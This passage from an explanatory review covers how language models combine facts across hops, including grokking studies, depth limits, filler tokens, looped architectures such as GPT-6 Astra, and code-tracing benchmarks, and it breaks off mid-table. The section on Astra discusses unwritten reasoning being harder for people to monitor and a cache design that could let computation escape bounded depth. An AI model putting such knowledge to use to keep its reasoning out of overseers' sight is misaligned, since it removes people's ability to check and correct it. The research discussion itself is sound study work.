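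Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing two ways the model can fit the data. It can memorize every answer separately, which in this experiment means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. Or it can store the single facts in its lower layers and a second copy in its upper layers, then retrieve one after the other, which takes at most 80,000 stored facts. The model learns to memorize faster, but the training procedure penalizes large parameters, which gradually moves the model toward the more compact solution. Consistent with this explanation, the delay shrank as the researchers added more two-hop examples per single fact. Adding entities while keeping that ratio fixed made no difference.

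The compact solution is also limited because the upper layers need a copy of a fact only if it appears as the second hop in training. The reserved facts never did, so the model could retrieve them in its lower layers but not in its upper ones. Questions that compare two entities, such as which of two people is older, don't have this problem because the model can retrieve both ages at once in its lower layers. It learned to answer these questions even when the ages were reserved facts.

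In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used almost the same design but tested the two hops separately. In the table, "practiced" facts are those that also appeared in two-hop training examples.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| practiced | practiced | reached 100% |
| reserved | practiced | rose later in training |
| practiced | reserved | stayed near chance |
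| reserved | reserved | stayed near chance |

The model needs two-hop practice only with the second fact. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the different tasks that the upper layers perform. In a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation to find a new fact. They get no practice at this from a fact that the model has seen only on its own.

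To check their explanation, the researchers continued training only the upper layers. They presented the reserved facts as internal representations instead of tokens and included no two-hop examples. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. This supports the view that the problem lies in the upper layers, but it doesn't show whether those layers lacked the facts, as Wang and colleagues proposed, or the ability to use them, because the extra training could have supplied both. Sharing parameters between lower and upper layers also helped, as the next section explains.

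The table matches the results of Balesni and colleagues. Their invented pairs correspond to the last row because the model had not been trained to combine either fact with another. A fictional person's favorite language followed by a real fact about that language corresponds to the second row, if ordinary training texts had trained the model to use the real fact in combinations. Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can join two facts as long as one is natural, but they tested only an invented fact followed by a natural one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the reverse order would fail.

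The distinction also matters for interpreting a study that used ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in two-hop statements, such as one about the birthday of a person's friend. With the best of nine formats for the additional training text, accuracy on two-hop questions reached 76% for people who had appeared in such statements, even if the later question-answering practice had left them out. For everyone else, it never exceeded 2%, although the models correctly answered up to 97% of single-hop questions about them. The models failed on three-hop questions for both groups.

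Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can join facts about a person only if that person appeared in combined statements during training. Their design cannot show whether this requirement applies to the person named in the question or to that person's friend or enemy. The two always came from the same group, so when the named person had never appeared in a combined statement, the friend or enemy hadn't either. In the experiment with real programming languages, the model sometimes answered correctly about fictional people who had never appeared in a combined statement. It is therefore more likely that the model needs training on combined statements that use the second fact.

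### How many layers a chain needs

Mathematical results about transformers, the type of network behind current language models, set limits on the chains that a given number of layers can follow. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered a single attention layer. The prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people and the professions of $n$ possible mothers, then asks for the profession of John's mother. The proof imagines three people who share this information:

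1. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't communicate with each other.
2. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye has to write her message without this information, so it must let Xavier find the profession of any possible mother.
3. With $n$ possible professions, there are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n \log_2 n$ bits to tell them apart. If Faye's message is shorter, two different lists must produce the same message, and Xavier will get at least one question wrong.
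4. An attention layer limits Faye's message in the same way. It combines all the professions into a weighted sum of $d$ numbers and one total weight. With $H$ sets of attention weights, called heads, and $p$ bits per number, the message has $H(d+1)p$ bits.

The layer therefore cannot answer every such question if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048 bits, so the limit takes effect at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

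More layers remove this obstacle, because one layer can find the mother and a later one can look up her profession. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, asked how the required number of layers grows with the length of the chain. In their task, the model must make $k$ hops, each going from a token to its most recent earlier occurrence and then to the token just after that occurrence.

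One layer per hop would be the obvious method, but attention updates all tokens at once, which allows a faster one. Suppose a chain runs from A0 to A8, and every token starts with a pointer to the next one. In each layer, every token looks at the token its pointer leads to and copies that token's pointer. This doubles the length of all the pointers:

| Doubling step | A0 looks at | A0's new pointer leads to | Hops covered |
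|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A1 | 1 |
| 1 | A1 | A2 | 2 |
| 2 | A2 | A4 | 4 |
| 3 | A4 | A8 | 8 |

The third step works because A4 has been doing the same thing and now has a pointer to A8. Eight hops therefore take three doubling steps. Two more layers find the initial pointers, for a total of five. In general, the method needs

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, so 1,000 hops would take 11. Sanford and colleagues also show that the number of layers must grow roughly in proportion to $\log k$ unless the model is very wide. This lower bound depends on an unproved but widely accepted conjecture about parallel computing. Models that they trained on the task followed the same pattern.

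Neither theorem predicts that current models will fail at two hops. The limit that Peng and colleagues found applies to one layer, and the formula above gives three layers for $k = 2$, while the models that Biran and colleagues tested have between 32 and 80. Both theorems also assume that the facts are in the prompt. The doubling method depends on this because all the intermediate tokens have to prepare their pointers at the same time. When the facts are in the model's parameters, the query about "Imagine" contains no token for John Lennon, so the model has to identify him before it can look up his spouse.

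Even then, two hops should not require many layers. The theorems describe what a network could compute with ideal parameters, which training on a particular set of texts may not produce. The eight-layer model trained by Wang and colleagues joined two practiced facts from memory almost perfectly, so it had enough layers for the task. Its failure on the reserved facts therefore came from its training rather than its depth.

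## Giving the model more steps of computation

A model that cannot join two facts in one forward pass can often do so with more computation. It can write out the intermediate step, receive extra tokens in the prompt, or run its layers more than once. Changes to its training data can also help it join facts within the layers it already has.

### Writing out the bridge entity

In the "Imagine" example, a model that answers immediately may identify John Lennon only after the layers that store his spouse have run. Written reasoning removes this problem by giving each hop the full depth of the network. Once the model has written Lennon's name, the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers to retrieve his spouse. If a model has $L$ layers and writes $t$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of layer steps grows from $L$ to $L(t+1)$.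 For 32 layers and 20 written tokens, that is 672 steps instead of 32.

In an ordinary transformer, writing a token is also the only way to get a result from the last layer back to the first. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, but each layer reads only the output of the layer below, so a result that first appears in layer 15 can reach layer 16 of a later token but not layer 8. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits ($\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$), far less than the thousands of numbers in the representation behind it, but a name is usually enough to convey a bridge entity.

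The main drawback is that the model takes longer to answer, because each token it writes requires another forward pass and the passes have to run one after another. In the position tests described earlier, thinking made Qwen3-8B less sensitive to where the evidence was, but the model used about six times as many output tokens.

Written steps don't supply a missing fact, and a wrong name in one step carries into every later step unless the model checks it. Written steps can also work poorly on questions with very many possible paths. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) cites a comparison task from the grokking study by Wang and colleagues, where a small model that had learned the facts in its parameters succeeded but written reasoning struggled.

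### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Newer models can combine some facts without writing out intermediate steps. A dataset from January 2026 tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model must answer immediately. In most of the questions, the intermediate answer is a number, which the model needs to identify an element, a US state or the winner of an award in a particular year.

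The dataset is designed to make guessing difficult. Each question template has many possible answers and intermediate values, so always choosing the most common one would score below 5% for either. The facts in a chain are unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them together. The dataset also avoids phrases such as "17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson without a separate lookup.

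| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge explains few of the errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly. When it wrote out its reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly.

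Filler tokens are extra text with no information about the answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. They are part of the input, so the model doesn't generate them. They give the model 300 more positions at which to compute but don't add sequential layer steps, because information still moves only upward through the layers. The benefit must come from parallel work, perhaps preparing several candidate facts at once.

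Repeating the question several times helped about as much. In the first copy, the model reads "which element has an atomic number equal to" before it reaches "Tesla". In the second copy, it can process those words after reading the whole question, which may be why repetition works.

A related test distinguishes recalling several facts from following a chain of dependent steps. In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed adding uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death as a test. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered this correctly in all 128 attempts. Across many similar sums, they scored 85.7% and 89.0%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can look up both numbers in a sum at the same time, but it can identify the element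 only after adding them.

Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so its scores may be inflated. The test used a partly written reply to prompt an immediate answer, limited the output to 20 tokens, and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong, but Gemini could still have reasoned without the service reporting it. The dataset's author put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini's near-chance results on four hops make such inflation less likely, since hidden written reasoning should have helped there too.

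### Running the same layers twice

Recurrent depth adds layer steps without adding written tokens. The model runs the same layers several times within one forward pass, so the result of the last layer can go back to the first as a full representation instead of a word. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, explained the method in September 2026 using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers:

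```
def forward_pass(x):
    for run in range(2):
        for layer in layers:      # 22 layers
            x = layer(x)
    return next_token_probabilities(x)
```

The input goes through 44 layer steps, but the model stores parameters for only 22 layers. In the "Imagine" example, the representation of Lennon passes through the layers that store who his spouse is during the second run, so the model has another chance to retrieve Yoko Ono. Back-patching had a similar effect, but a looped model is designed to include the second run, and training can adapt the layers to it.

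Looping also helps a model combine facts it has learned only separately, because a fact stored once in shared layers is available for either hop. Wang and colleagues found that a model with shared layers could combine the reserved facts that their ordinary model could not. According to Venuto and Venuto, a 2026 study by Kohli and co-authors obtained the same result, and their looped models could follow longer chains than they were trained on if they ran more loops when answering.

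Layer sharing dates back to Universal Transformers (2018), which applied one layer repeatedly and used a small learned function to determine when to stop for each token. Later designs repeat a group of layers. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) adds a router, a small network that gives some tokens more runs than others. Another 2025 model puts four shared layers between two initial and two final ones, and it was trained with varying numbers of loops so that users can choose how many to run. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday understanding, largely leveled off after eight loops, but its score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems, continued to improve with more loops.

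Raschka describes an experiment from *Beyond Parameters* (2025) in which looping improved multi-step math but left the amount of memorized information almost unchanged. Looping should therefore help a model combine two facts it has learned, but not if it hasn't learned one of them.

Reusing layers saves memory for parameters, but running 22 layers twice still takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. Each run also needs its own entries in the cache of attention keys and values for earlier tokens. The Nanbeige researchers tried sharing these entries between runs, which halved the cache but made the model worse. They chose two runs because a third added little improvement for the resources it used.

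Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarizes, estimates that looping cuts the training computation needed for the same prediction quality by 6.8% to 18%. SMELT's comparison is stricter because its looped and ordinary models had about the same parameter count, computation per token and cache size.

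### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

Interest in looping grew in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Rohan Subramani tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts he wrote, most of them multi-hop questions. He told the models to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model.

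Several prompts form a series. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person after whom a city's airport is named, and the prompts differ in how they identify the city:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It names Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
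| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on every prompt. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

Replacing "Ulm" with a reference to Einstein's birthplace added one easy step, yet it cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%, a drop too large to plausibly be due to chance. The eight-point difference between the two middle rows could easily be chance. The 20% score is weak evidence that Astra ever completed the longest chain. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that guessed among the seven matching elements would be right about 14% of the time.

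Subramani asked the same 24 questions repeatedly, so the number of samples makes the test look broader than it is. The questions show a clear difference between the two models but don't give a reliable average for multi-hop questions. He made up many of them himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training.

Astra did even better when the prompt supplied the facts. On a lookup test with 1,000 questions, it scored 100% on chains of up to ten hops without written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% overall. With the facts in the prompt, the doubling method described in the previous section would need only five layers for ten hops. That method doesn't work for facts stored in the model's parameters, so the result doesn't show that Astra can recall ten learned facts in sequence.

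The same distinction appeared in the January dataset. When the prompt included a table of all possible facts for each hop and repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Without the tables, every model scored near chance on four-hop questions.

### Whether looping explains the improvement

Subramani suspects that looping is responsible, even if it at most doubles the number of layer steps. A second run would give Astra another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers, and it could pass on far more information than a written token.

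OpenAI has emphasized other causes. In a statement that Raschka reproduces, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation graph, meaning the length of its longest chain of dependent operations, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was making models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Reasoning that a model does not write down is harder for people to check. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed a decline in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture.

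These statements do not rule out looping. Running all the layers twice would double the depth, which is within Pachocki's limit. Subramani objects that "more intelligent" is not a mechanism, since something in the model must let it retrieve and combine more facts. That is fair, but better training could also provide a mechanism, for example by leading the model to store facts in a form that works for both the first and second hops. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-4 in the January dataset shows that there were large gains before Astra.

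OpenAI has not officially confirmed that Astra is looped. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping, which suggests that Astra uses some. Raschka considers looping highly likely but thinks that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's performance. He also notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. Astra's broader results support some role for training. Without written reasoning, it scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require a lot of knowledge, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5.

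A limit on depth may also fail to limit how many steps a model can compute in sequence. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) describes a looped design in which later runs overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones. If each token gets ten runs but the cache has room for only five, the sixth run replaces the first run's entry. The next token's first run can then read the result of that sixth run. This lets a result return to an early layer without being written out as a word, so the sequence of steps can grow with each token. OpenAI has not said how Astra's cache works or whether its depth figure covers one token or a whole response, so this is only a possibility.

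The same article tested long sequences of simple arithmetic without written reasoning. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol, and seven times as many as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to 50%. Some problems allowed statistical shortcuts, and on versions designed to block them, Astra's lead over the other models was about threefold. If the depth figure applies to a single token, a difference of at most two in depth does not by itself explain a sevenfold difference in the number of steps. Astra may use its layers more efficiently, carry results between tokens, or still rely on some shortcuts.

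A direct test would be to train two models on the same data, one with looping and one without, and compare them on multi-hop questions. The small experiments with shared layers make it plausible that looping contributes, but nobody has published such a comparison for Astra.

### The identity bridge

Changes to the training data can help ordinary models join facts without extra layers or written steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) addresses the mismatch between a name as an output and the same name as an input. The researchers add a training example, which they call an identity bridge, to the facts "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". This example has "Hay" as both the input and the correct output.

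The researchers trained small models on invented facts of this form, but no two-hop examples. Each person had one to nine relations that could serve as the first hop, and the second hop always used the same relation. With one first-hop relation, models in the style of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine. Penalizing large parameters more strongly, or starting parameters at smaller values, restored much of the lost accuracy.

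The models did not necessarily learn to take two steps. Lin and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which each input token gives a score to every possible answer, and the highest total wins. The following invented scores show how it can answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?" Kit is another person, born in Marl:

| Token | Hay | Kit | Showing | Marl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
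| spouse | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| birthplace | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The relations only determine whether the answer is a person or a town. Showing beats Marl because Russ adds one point to Showing's score, although no training example connects Russ to Showing. That point comes from the identity bridge, which is training on "Hay" as both input and output. This training gives Hay high scores for itself and for Showing. Russ must also produce a high score for Hay, and the training procedure favors compact solutions that reuse patterns, so Russ acquires part of Hay's high score for Showing.

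The researchers prove that, with one first-hop relation and many entities, this simplified model prefers the correct two-hop answer with the identity bridge and fails without it. The proof assumes that training reaches the most compact solution. The scores inside the GPT-2 model showed the same pattern, which suggests that it had learned a direct association between Russ and Showing. This may explain why accuracy fell with more relations. If Russ's spouse, teacher and doctor were born in different towns, the model will associate Russ with all three towns and still have to determine which one answers the question.

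The benefit was also limited to names that had an identity example. When the researchers kept these examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely matched the proportion they kept. The models had not learned a general rule that any name can serve as both output and input.

Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining gives large language models something like an identity bridge, because these models can already repeat a name on request. They fine-tuned several models on single facts and then used prompts that left out the first relation, such as one asking where a novel "was born". The probability of the author's birthplace rose most for questions that the models answered correctly, which again suggests a direct association. But the ability to repeat names cannot be enough, because the pretrained models that Balesni and colleagues tested still performed at chance on questions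 that combined two newly learned facts.

### Practicing facts in the second position

In October 2026, Venuto and Venuto tried to get a model to apply a skill it already had to facts it had seen only individually. They followed the design of Wang and colleagues, in which these facts never appear in two-hop examples. They used an eight-layer GPT-2-like model and a smaller network of 200 entities and 20 relations.

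Their change was to show every fact a second time with a placeholder in front:

| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question | Russ | spouse | birthplace | Showing |
| Ordinary fact | Hay | birthplace | | Showing |
| Fact with placeholder | placeholder | Hay | birthplace | Showing |

The placeholder moves "birthplace" to the position it has in a two-hop question. It also puts "Hay" in the second position, where a two-hop model can work out the bridge entity after reading "Russ" and "spouse". The new example adds no information to the original fact.

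With this change, the model eventually answered all the two-hop questions about reserved facts, while the same model without it stayed near zero. As in the earlier grokking experiments, the improvement came long after the model had learned its training data. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

- If only the reserved facts had placeholders, the model did not learn to combine them.
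- If all the other facts but only some of the reserved ones had placeholders, it learned to combine only part of the reserved facts.
- If the training data had no two-hop examples, it failed on every kind of two-hop question.

The model therefore seems to need two-hop examples to learn how to combine facts. It also seems to need a shared format to apply that skill to the reserved facts. This supports the earlier conclusion that eight layers are enough and that the failure comes from training.

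The researchers also tried adding identity bridges without two-hop examples, but accuracy on two-hop questions was zero. Their network had 20 relations that could appear in either hop, compared with at most nine first-hop relations and one second-hop relation in Lin and colleagues' study. The result fits the decline that Lin and colleagues saw as the number of relations rose, but the datasets differ too much to compare directly.

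On the original network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the placeholder method improved accuracy more slowly and did not reach 100% before training ended. Giving placeholders to only some of the reserved facts produced no improvement there. The method also relies on every question having the same three positions. In ordinary text, the words for the second hop can appear almost anywhere, so a single placeholder would not line them up.

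## Tracing calls and imports through supplied code

A model can follow the wrong link, stop too early or lose track of a value even when all the relevant files are in its context. Code should be easier to trace than prose, because a program has to identify every function and file it uses precisely enough for a computer to find it, while prose can leave readers to work out that "she" is Clara Voss.

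### Kinds of dependency

The checkout program from the first section has three kinds of hop: an import, a re-export and a value read from a configuration file. A slightly larger version adds inheritance and a call whose target depends on an object's type. The `pricing` folder and `rates.json` stay the same:

```
# rules.py
from pricing import get_rate

class Rule:
    def rate(self):
        return get_rate()
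    def apply(self, price):
        return price * (1 + self.rate())

class ExemptRule(Rule):
    def rate(self):
        return 0

# checkout.py
from rules import Rule, ExemptRule
def total(price, exempt):
    rule = ExemptRule() if exempt else Rule()
    return rule.apply(price)
```

`ExemptRule` doesn't define `apply`, so it inherits the method from `Rule`. That method calls `self.rate()`, where `self` is the object that `total` created. For an exempt customer, Python runs the `rate` method in `ExemptRule`, and a price of 100 gives a total of 100. A reader who assumes that `apply` uses the `rate` method just above it gets 125.

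| Dependency | In the checkout program | When reading the text is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Import | `checkout.py` imports from `rules.py` | The program chooses the module while it runs |
| Re-export | `pricing/__init__.py` passes on `get_rate` from `regional.py` | A condition decides which module supplies the function |
| Inheritance | `ExemptRule` uses `apply` from `Rule` | The object's class depends on earlier steps |
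| Call that depends on type | `self.rate()` runs one of two methods | Here, because the value of `exempt` decides |
| Configuration value | `regional.py` opens `rates.json` | The file's name or location comes from outside the code |

A model can trace the first three in this program just by reading the code. For the call to `self.rate()`, it has to simulate the program's state, meaning the values its variables hold when the call runs. The configuration file is a borderline case because the code names `rates.json` but does not specify the folder where the program is running, which is where Python looks for the file.

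The call chain, the sequence of files whose functions run, also depends on this state. It contains only `checkout.py` and `rules.py` for an exempt customer, and also includes `pricing/regional.py` for other customers. It never includes `pricing/__init__.py`, because the import has already linked the name `get_rate` to the function. It never includes `rates.json` either, because that file contains no functions. A model still needs these two files to work out the total of 125.

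Real programs cause the same confusion. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In one Java program, the model named the `close` method of `Directory`, the object's declared type, but at run time the object was a `ZipRODirectory`, which has its own `close` method. In a JavaScript program, the model listed a function from an `else` branch that did not run for the given input.

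### Predicting the output of a test

In *RepoReasoner* (July 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues established the correct answers by running programs. They started with 100 Python repositories, mainly scientific software, ran each one's tests and recorded every function call. Only 14 repositories reached the final set, which has 858 questions about outputs and 169 about call chains.

A software test usually compares a result with an expected value. For the output questions, the researchers hid the expected value and asked the model to supply it. One test creates a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes, then checks that the shape of its temperature data is `(90, 180, 1)`. The final 1 does not appear elsewhere in the test, so the model has to trace it through functions and classes in other files.

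In the oracle context, the model received the files whose code ran during the test. In the other settings, a BM25 search with the test's code chose the files, up to 10,000 or 30,000 tokens. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025. The table gives the share of first answers that were correct:

| Model | Oracle | Oracle, rewritten tests | BM25, 10,000 tokens | BM25, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
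| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 62.4% | 58.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 43.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 failed on 41.5% of questions when given 10,000 tokens of BM25 search results and on 30.9% when given the right files, so better search would remove only about a quarter of its errors. At least one of its five attempts was correct for 80.3% of questions.

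Some of the remaining errors were not failures to trace the code. Scoring requires an exact match, so `abc` without quotation marks counts as wrong when the answer is `'abc'`. In a sample of failures checked by hand, 50% to 83% of the errors were actual wrong values, depending on the model. The oracle context may also be incomplete, because it contains only files with code that ran. For the checkout program, it would include `regional.py` but omit `rates.json`, so no model could determine the rate.

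Other features make the test easier. The researchers accept either a variable's name or its value, and in one case the answer was `expected`, which a model could guess from the test alone.

### Rewritten tests and longer contexts

The original tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. To counter this, Wang and colleagues had a language model change the inputs to each test. They left the program unchanged, ran the new test, and used the actual result as the new answer. All seven models scored lower on the new tests in the oracle setting, by 3.0 to 8.8 points, and the researchers attribute the drop to memorization.

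Harder inputs are another possible cause. The rewriting was meant to produce more complex tests, with edge cases and different types of data. In one example, the new input contained invalid attributes that models failed to detect.

The BM25 results favor this second explanation. With 10,000 tokens of context, no model's score fell by more than 2.5 points after rewriting, and one rose by 0.5. If memorization explained the loss, the loss should have been at least as large when the files were incomplete, because a model can repeat a memorized answer without the right files. Harder inputs fit the pattern better because they make the most difference when the model has the code it needs to attempt the calculation. Memorization may still account for part of the loss.

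Expanding the BM25 context from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens lowered Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B's score by 2.6 points and Gemini's by 1.9. DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, and the other four models improved by 0.9 to 4.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on code makes a model more sensitive to irrelevant text. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single pair of models, the general version of Qwen-2.5-14B, which improved, and the coding version, which declined.

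### Precision and recall on call chains

In the call-chain questions, the model gets a test and a pool of files and has to list the files whose code runs. Precision and recall here count files instead of passages:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct files listed}}{\text{all files listed}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct files listed}}{\text{all files in the chain}}.$$

Suppose a longer checkout program runs functions in five files: `checkout.py`, `rules.py`, `pricing/regional.py`, `storage.py` and `parser.py`. A model that lists only the first two has 100% precision (2/2) and 40% recall (2/5). A model that lists all five along with five unrelated files has 50% precision and 100% recall.

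Five of the seven models resembled the first case. Their scores appear below for pools in which half the files were relevant and for the oracle setting, in which all were:

| Model | Precision, half relevant | Recall, half relevant | Precision, oracle | Recall, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 95.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.6% | 37.2% | 91.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 81.4% | 31.8% | 91.2% | 35.5% |
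| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 66.9% | 32.1% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 47.5% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

The other two, Qwen-2.5-14B and its coding version, scored below 42% on both measures in both settings. When half the files were relevant, most of their failures were empty or unreadable answers.

Every file in the oracle pool belonged to the chain, so a model could have copied the whole list, but DeepSeek-R1 left out almost two thirds of the chain on average. After examining 100 failures, Wang and colleagues concluded that models find the files a test imports directly but miss those further along. That would explain the high precision, since a direct import is easy to see and usually relevant. The scores cannot confirm this conclusion because they do not separate early hops from later ones.

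The setup may also have limited recall. The paper describes the pool in one place as containing every file in the chain, and in another as containing only some of them. If some files were missing but still counted in the score, full recall would have been nearly impossible. Missing files would not explain all of the omissions, because Gemini reached 55.8% on the same questions.

### SWE-QA

*SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), presented at the language resources conference LREC, tested whether models could explain how pieces of code work together. It used 9,072 multiple-choice questions from 12 Python repositories. About half connect the definition of a function or class with a place that uses it, and the rest involve two interacting parts and three excerpts. One question, about the plotting library Matplotlib, is how a size set to zero in one file affects the layout produced by another.

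Two other datasets have similar names. *SWE-QA* (2025) has 720 questions from 15 repositories, and *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) filters out questions that strong models can answer without exploring the code. Their scores are not comparable with the scores that Elkoussy and Perez report.

Llama-3.3-70B scored highest of 15 models from 2024 and 2025, at 74.41%, when the prompt contained only the relevant excerpts. It scored 78.75% on questions with two excerpts and 69.98% on those with three. Adding distractors lowered its overall score by only 0.1 points. Finding the excerpts was harder, as an embedding search using the question as the query found 45% of the relevant excerpts in its top ten results.

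The ranking of the models casts doubt on the answer key. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.98%, below the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged about 66%. Llama-3.2-3B had also written the questions, the correct answers and the distractors, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with that model. The researchers corrected 66 answers, but only where at least 11 of 12 models agreed on a different choice, so wrong answers on which the models disagreed would have remained.

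This also weakens their finding that written reasoning gave no consistent benefit. Reasoning models did clearly better in a test, discussed below, in which people checked the answers.

### Putting files in order

*DependEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a shuffled set of files and asked them to put each file after the ones it uses. For the original checkout program, the correct order of the Python files is `pricing/regional.py`, `pricing/__init__.py`, `checkout.py`. The whole order has to be right, so a random guess with three files would succeed one time in six.

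The researchers derived the answers from import statements, so the task does not require a model to simulate the program. Static analysis, in which ordinary software examines code without running it, can find these imports directly. The task included 180 questions in each of eight programming languages.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had the highest average score, about 70%, with results ranging from 48.3% for Java to 88.8% for JavaScript. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 42%. The models therefore failed on many dependencies that the text states explicitly. The evaluation covered more than 25 models released between 2023 and early 2025, and the leading ones answered without the extended written reasoning that later models use.

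### Naming a dependency and tracing it

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe*, removed imports and calls between a repository's functions altogether. Each of their 12,553 questions concerns one function of up to 100 lines. The following lines show the three relationships they tested:

```
1  rate = 0.25
2  if exempt:
3      rate = 0
4  total = price * (1 + rate)
```

- **Data dependency:** `total` depends on `rate`, because line 4 uses its value.
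- **Control dependency:** line 3 depends on line 2, which decides whether it runs.
- **Information flow:** `exempt` influences `total` although line 4 does not use it. The influence passes from `exempt` to `rate` on line 3 and then to `total`.

The model had to say whether a relationship exists and, if so, give a valid sequence of steps. In a separate task, it had to list everything that influences a given variable or line. An analysis tool produced the first version of the answers, which two researchers then checked by hand. The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including these five, on a subset of 1,584 questions:

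| Model | Naming a dependency, F1 | Fully correct traces | Complete lists of sources |
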